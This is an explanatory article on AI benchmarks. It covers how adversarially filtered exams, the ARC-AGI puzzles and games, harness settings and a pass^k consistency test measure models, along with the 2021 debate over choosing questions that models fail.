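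The filter made low first scores almost certain, so those scores are weak evidence of how much models knew in 2025. The models' stated confidence is more informative, and for most models it differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. A model with a gap that large might claim to be 80% sure and be right 8% of the time.

This kind of filter also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that gives the right answer appears to fail and the organizers keep the question. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Expert reviewers can catch such mistakes, but few people are qualified to check each question.

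### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles rather than questions that require specialist knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers does not help.

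Larger language models did not help much either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% for five years. They rose in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on the examples in each puzzle and OpenAI built models that reason at length before answering. The table gives winning scores from the ARC contests, mostly from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

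| Version | Released | Earlier contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | No earlier contest | 72.56% (2026) |

The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on many similar puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used ARC-AGI's number codes for colors, which the prompt had not mentioned. Developers can prepare a model for the test without the secret questions. They can have it generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train it on the successful reasoning.

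ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses small games instead of puzzles in a fixed format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what each button does and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects. To check that two games were different enough, they tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, with largely different mechanics.

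According to the foundation, people can solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished it, so a typical person might not finish all of them.

A model earns credit for solving a level in few moves. If a representative good human player needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

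A model scores 100% if it takes as many actions as the person and 25% if it takes twice as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

When the test was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model that matched the human player on the first level of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7% on that game. If it did this in about one game out of 13 and scored nothing in the others, its total would be 0.50%. The early models were therefore failing at the games, not just playing them slowly.

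### What a model remembers between moves

The scores soon depended heavily on the software around the model, called a harness. It sends the model each new picture of the game, passes on the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. The foundation gave all models the same brief prompt and no tools, and excluded specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard. In its trials, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain people's insights about particular games, and that these insights do not carry over to new games.

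OpenAI raised a narrower objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed a long history so the model could continue. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

Neither setting gives the model a hint about the games. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to work out the rules again before each move, and it wastes actions when it repeats an experiment. Because the scoring rule squares the ratio of actions, these wasted actions lower the score sharply.

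By September the foundation was publishing results for two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

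Scores on the standard setup kept rising. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 79%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. The adapter result is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, since remembering its own reasoning is useful in almost any long task. The contest results in the table are weaker evidence of general ability because contestants could build systems specifically for these games. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard for that reason.

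Even on the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, a gain of 6.6 units of log-odds at about five times the pace in the ten-year example. Some of the apparent speed comes from the squared scoring rule, which makes a steady fall in wasted actions look more sudden, much as all-or-nothing scoring did for GPT-3's arithmetic. Changes in the standard setup since March may also have helped. But wasting fewer actions could not by itself have taken a model from failing nearly every game to solving most of them.

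In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive. Astra had written the rules of each game in its own compact notation, and he had argued for years that AI systems needed explicit models of this kind. He denied that success on ARC-AGI proved general intelligence, and thought the main unknown was how robust the ability would be outside such tests. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

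### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Other researchers looked for questions that people find easy and models still get wrong. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers once stated on their website that the nine people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out that claim.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently models answer such questions. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants by changing names, the order of clauses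 or details of the picture. The final test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

The scoring reverses the pass@k measure that Chen and colleagues used for Codex. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right, while pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If a model answers the same question *n* times and is right *c* times,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

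Each model answered every question six times. If five answers were right, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six include a correct one, but pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four are all correct. The researchers multiplied the pass^4 values of a family's four questions to get its score, which is the chance of getting 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
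|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The stricter rule separates models whose single-try scores are almost the same. On Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, the top single-try scores would already count as highly saturated, at 0.89, while the family scores would reach only 0.48.

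The family scores reflect repeated failures on particular questions as well as random lapses. If Astra's errors were spread at random over questions and tries, its single-try score of 97.8% means it would answer 16 in a row correctly only 70% of the time. It managed this 92.4% of the time because it failed a few questions on almost every try and answered the rest correctly nearly every time. On average across the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. Different models also often failed the same version of a question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 had trouble with one variant and few problems with the other three.

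About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

It is less clear whether people are more reliable. Four people tried the original question in each family without tools and were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores. Most of their mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when copying a list. They did not try the variants or repeat any questions, but someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four in a family right only 68% of the time.

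Selecting questions because models fail them can also let in many faulty ones. Of the 251 question families that remained after the human test, a further check removed 115 (46%) for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong official answers or variants that changed the task. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions do not represent everyday use, because they chose them to expose weaknesses. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the weaknesses were not limited to the models used to select the questions.

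### The dispute of 2021

Researchers had argued about choosing questions that models fail long before these tests existed. In 2021 Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, a researcher at Google, published *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They agreed that models had outgrown the standard language tests, but rejected this way of replacing them. They argued that it guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities researchers want to measure. They wanted tests that cover the intended skill, have reliable answers, contain enough questions to detect small improvements, and discourage models with harmful social biases.

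Later results support much of Bowman and Dahl's criticism. When questions were chosen because models failed them, BIG-Bench Hard ended up with tasks that models could solve with a better prompt, and Humanity's Last Exam with a disproportionate number of questions whose reference answers were wrong. Dynabench's defenders could reply that a random sample of ordinary questions would contain very few that leading models still get wrong. Rare failures matter in a system that millions of people use, and Kiela and colleagues had justified their method on the grounds that researchers need to know how models behave in the worst case. They also recommended combining questions that models fail with ordinary ones, which would address part of the criticism.

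Deborah Raji and colleagues made a more basic criticism the same year in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After walking through its rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks such as GLUE and ImageNet resemble the museum, because any finite set of tasks reflects its makers' choices. A high score therefore cannot establish general ability, however hard or numerous the questions are.

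Their argument applies equally to low scores. Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when they were already useful for professional programming. A near-perfect score six months later did not show whether they could handle open-ended work. Bowman and Dahl's proposals could make either score a more trustworthy measure of performance on the games, but not a measure of everything else. Raji and colleagues recommended narrower tests, each tied to a particular use. FrontierCode, which grades a change by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, comes close to this.
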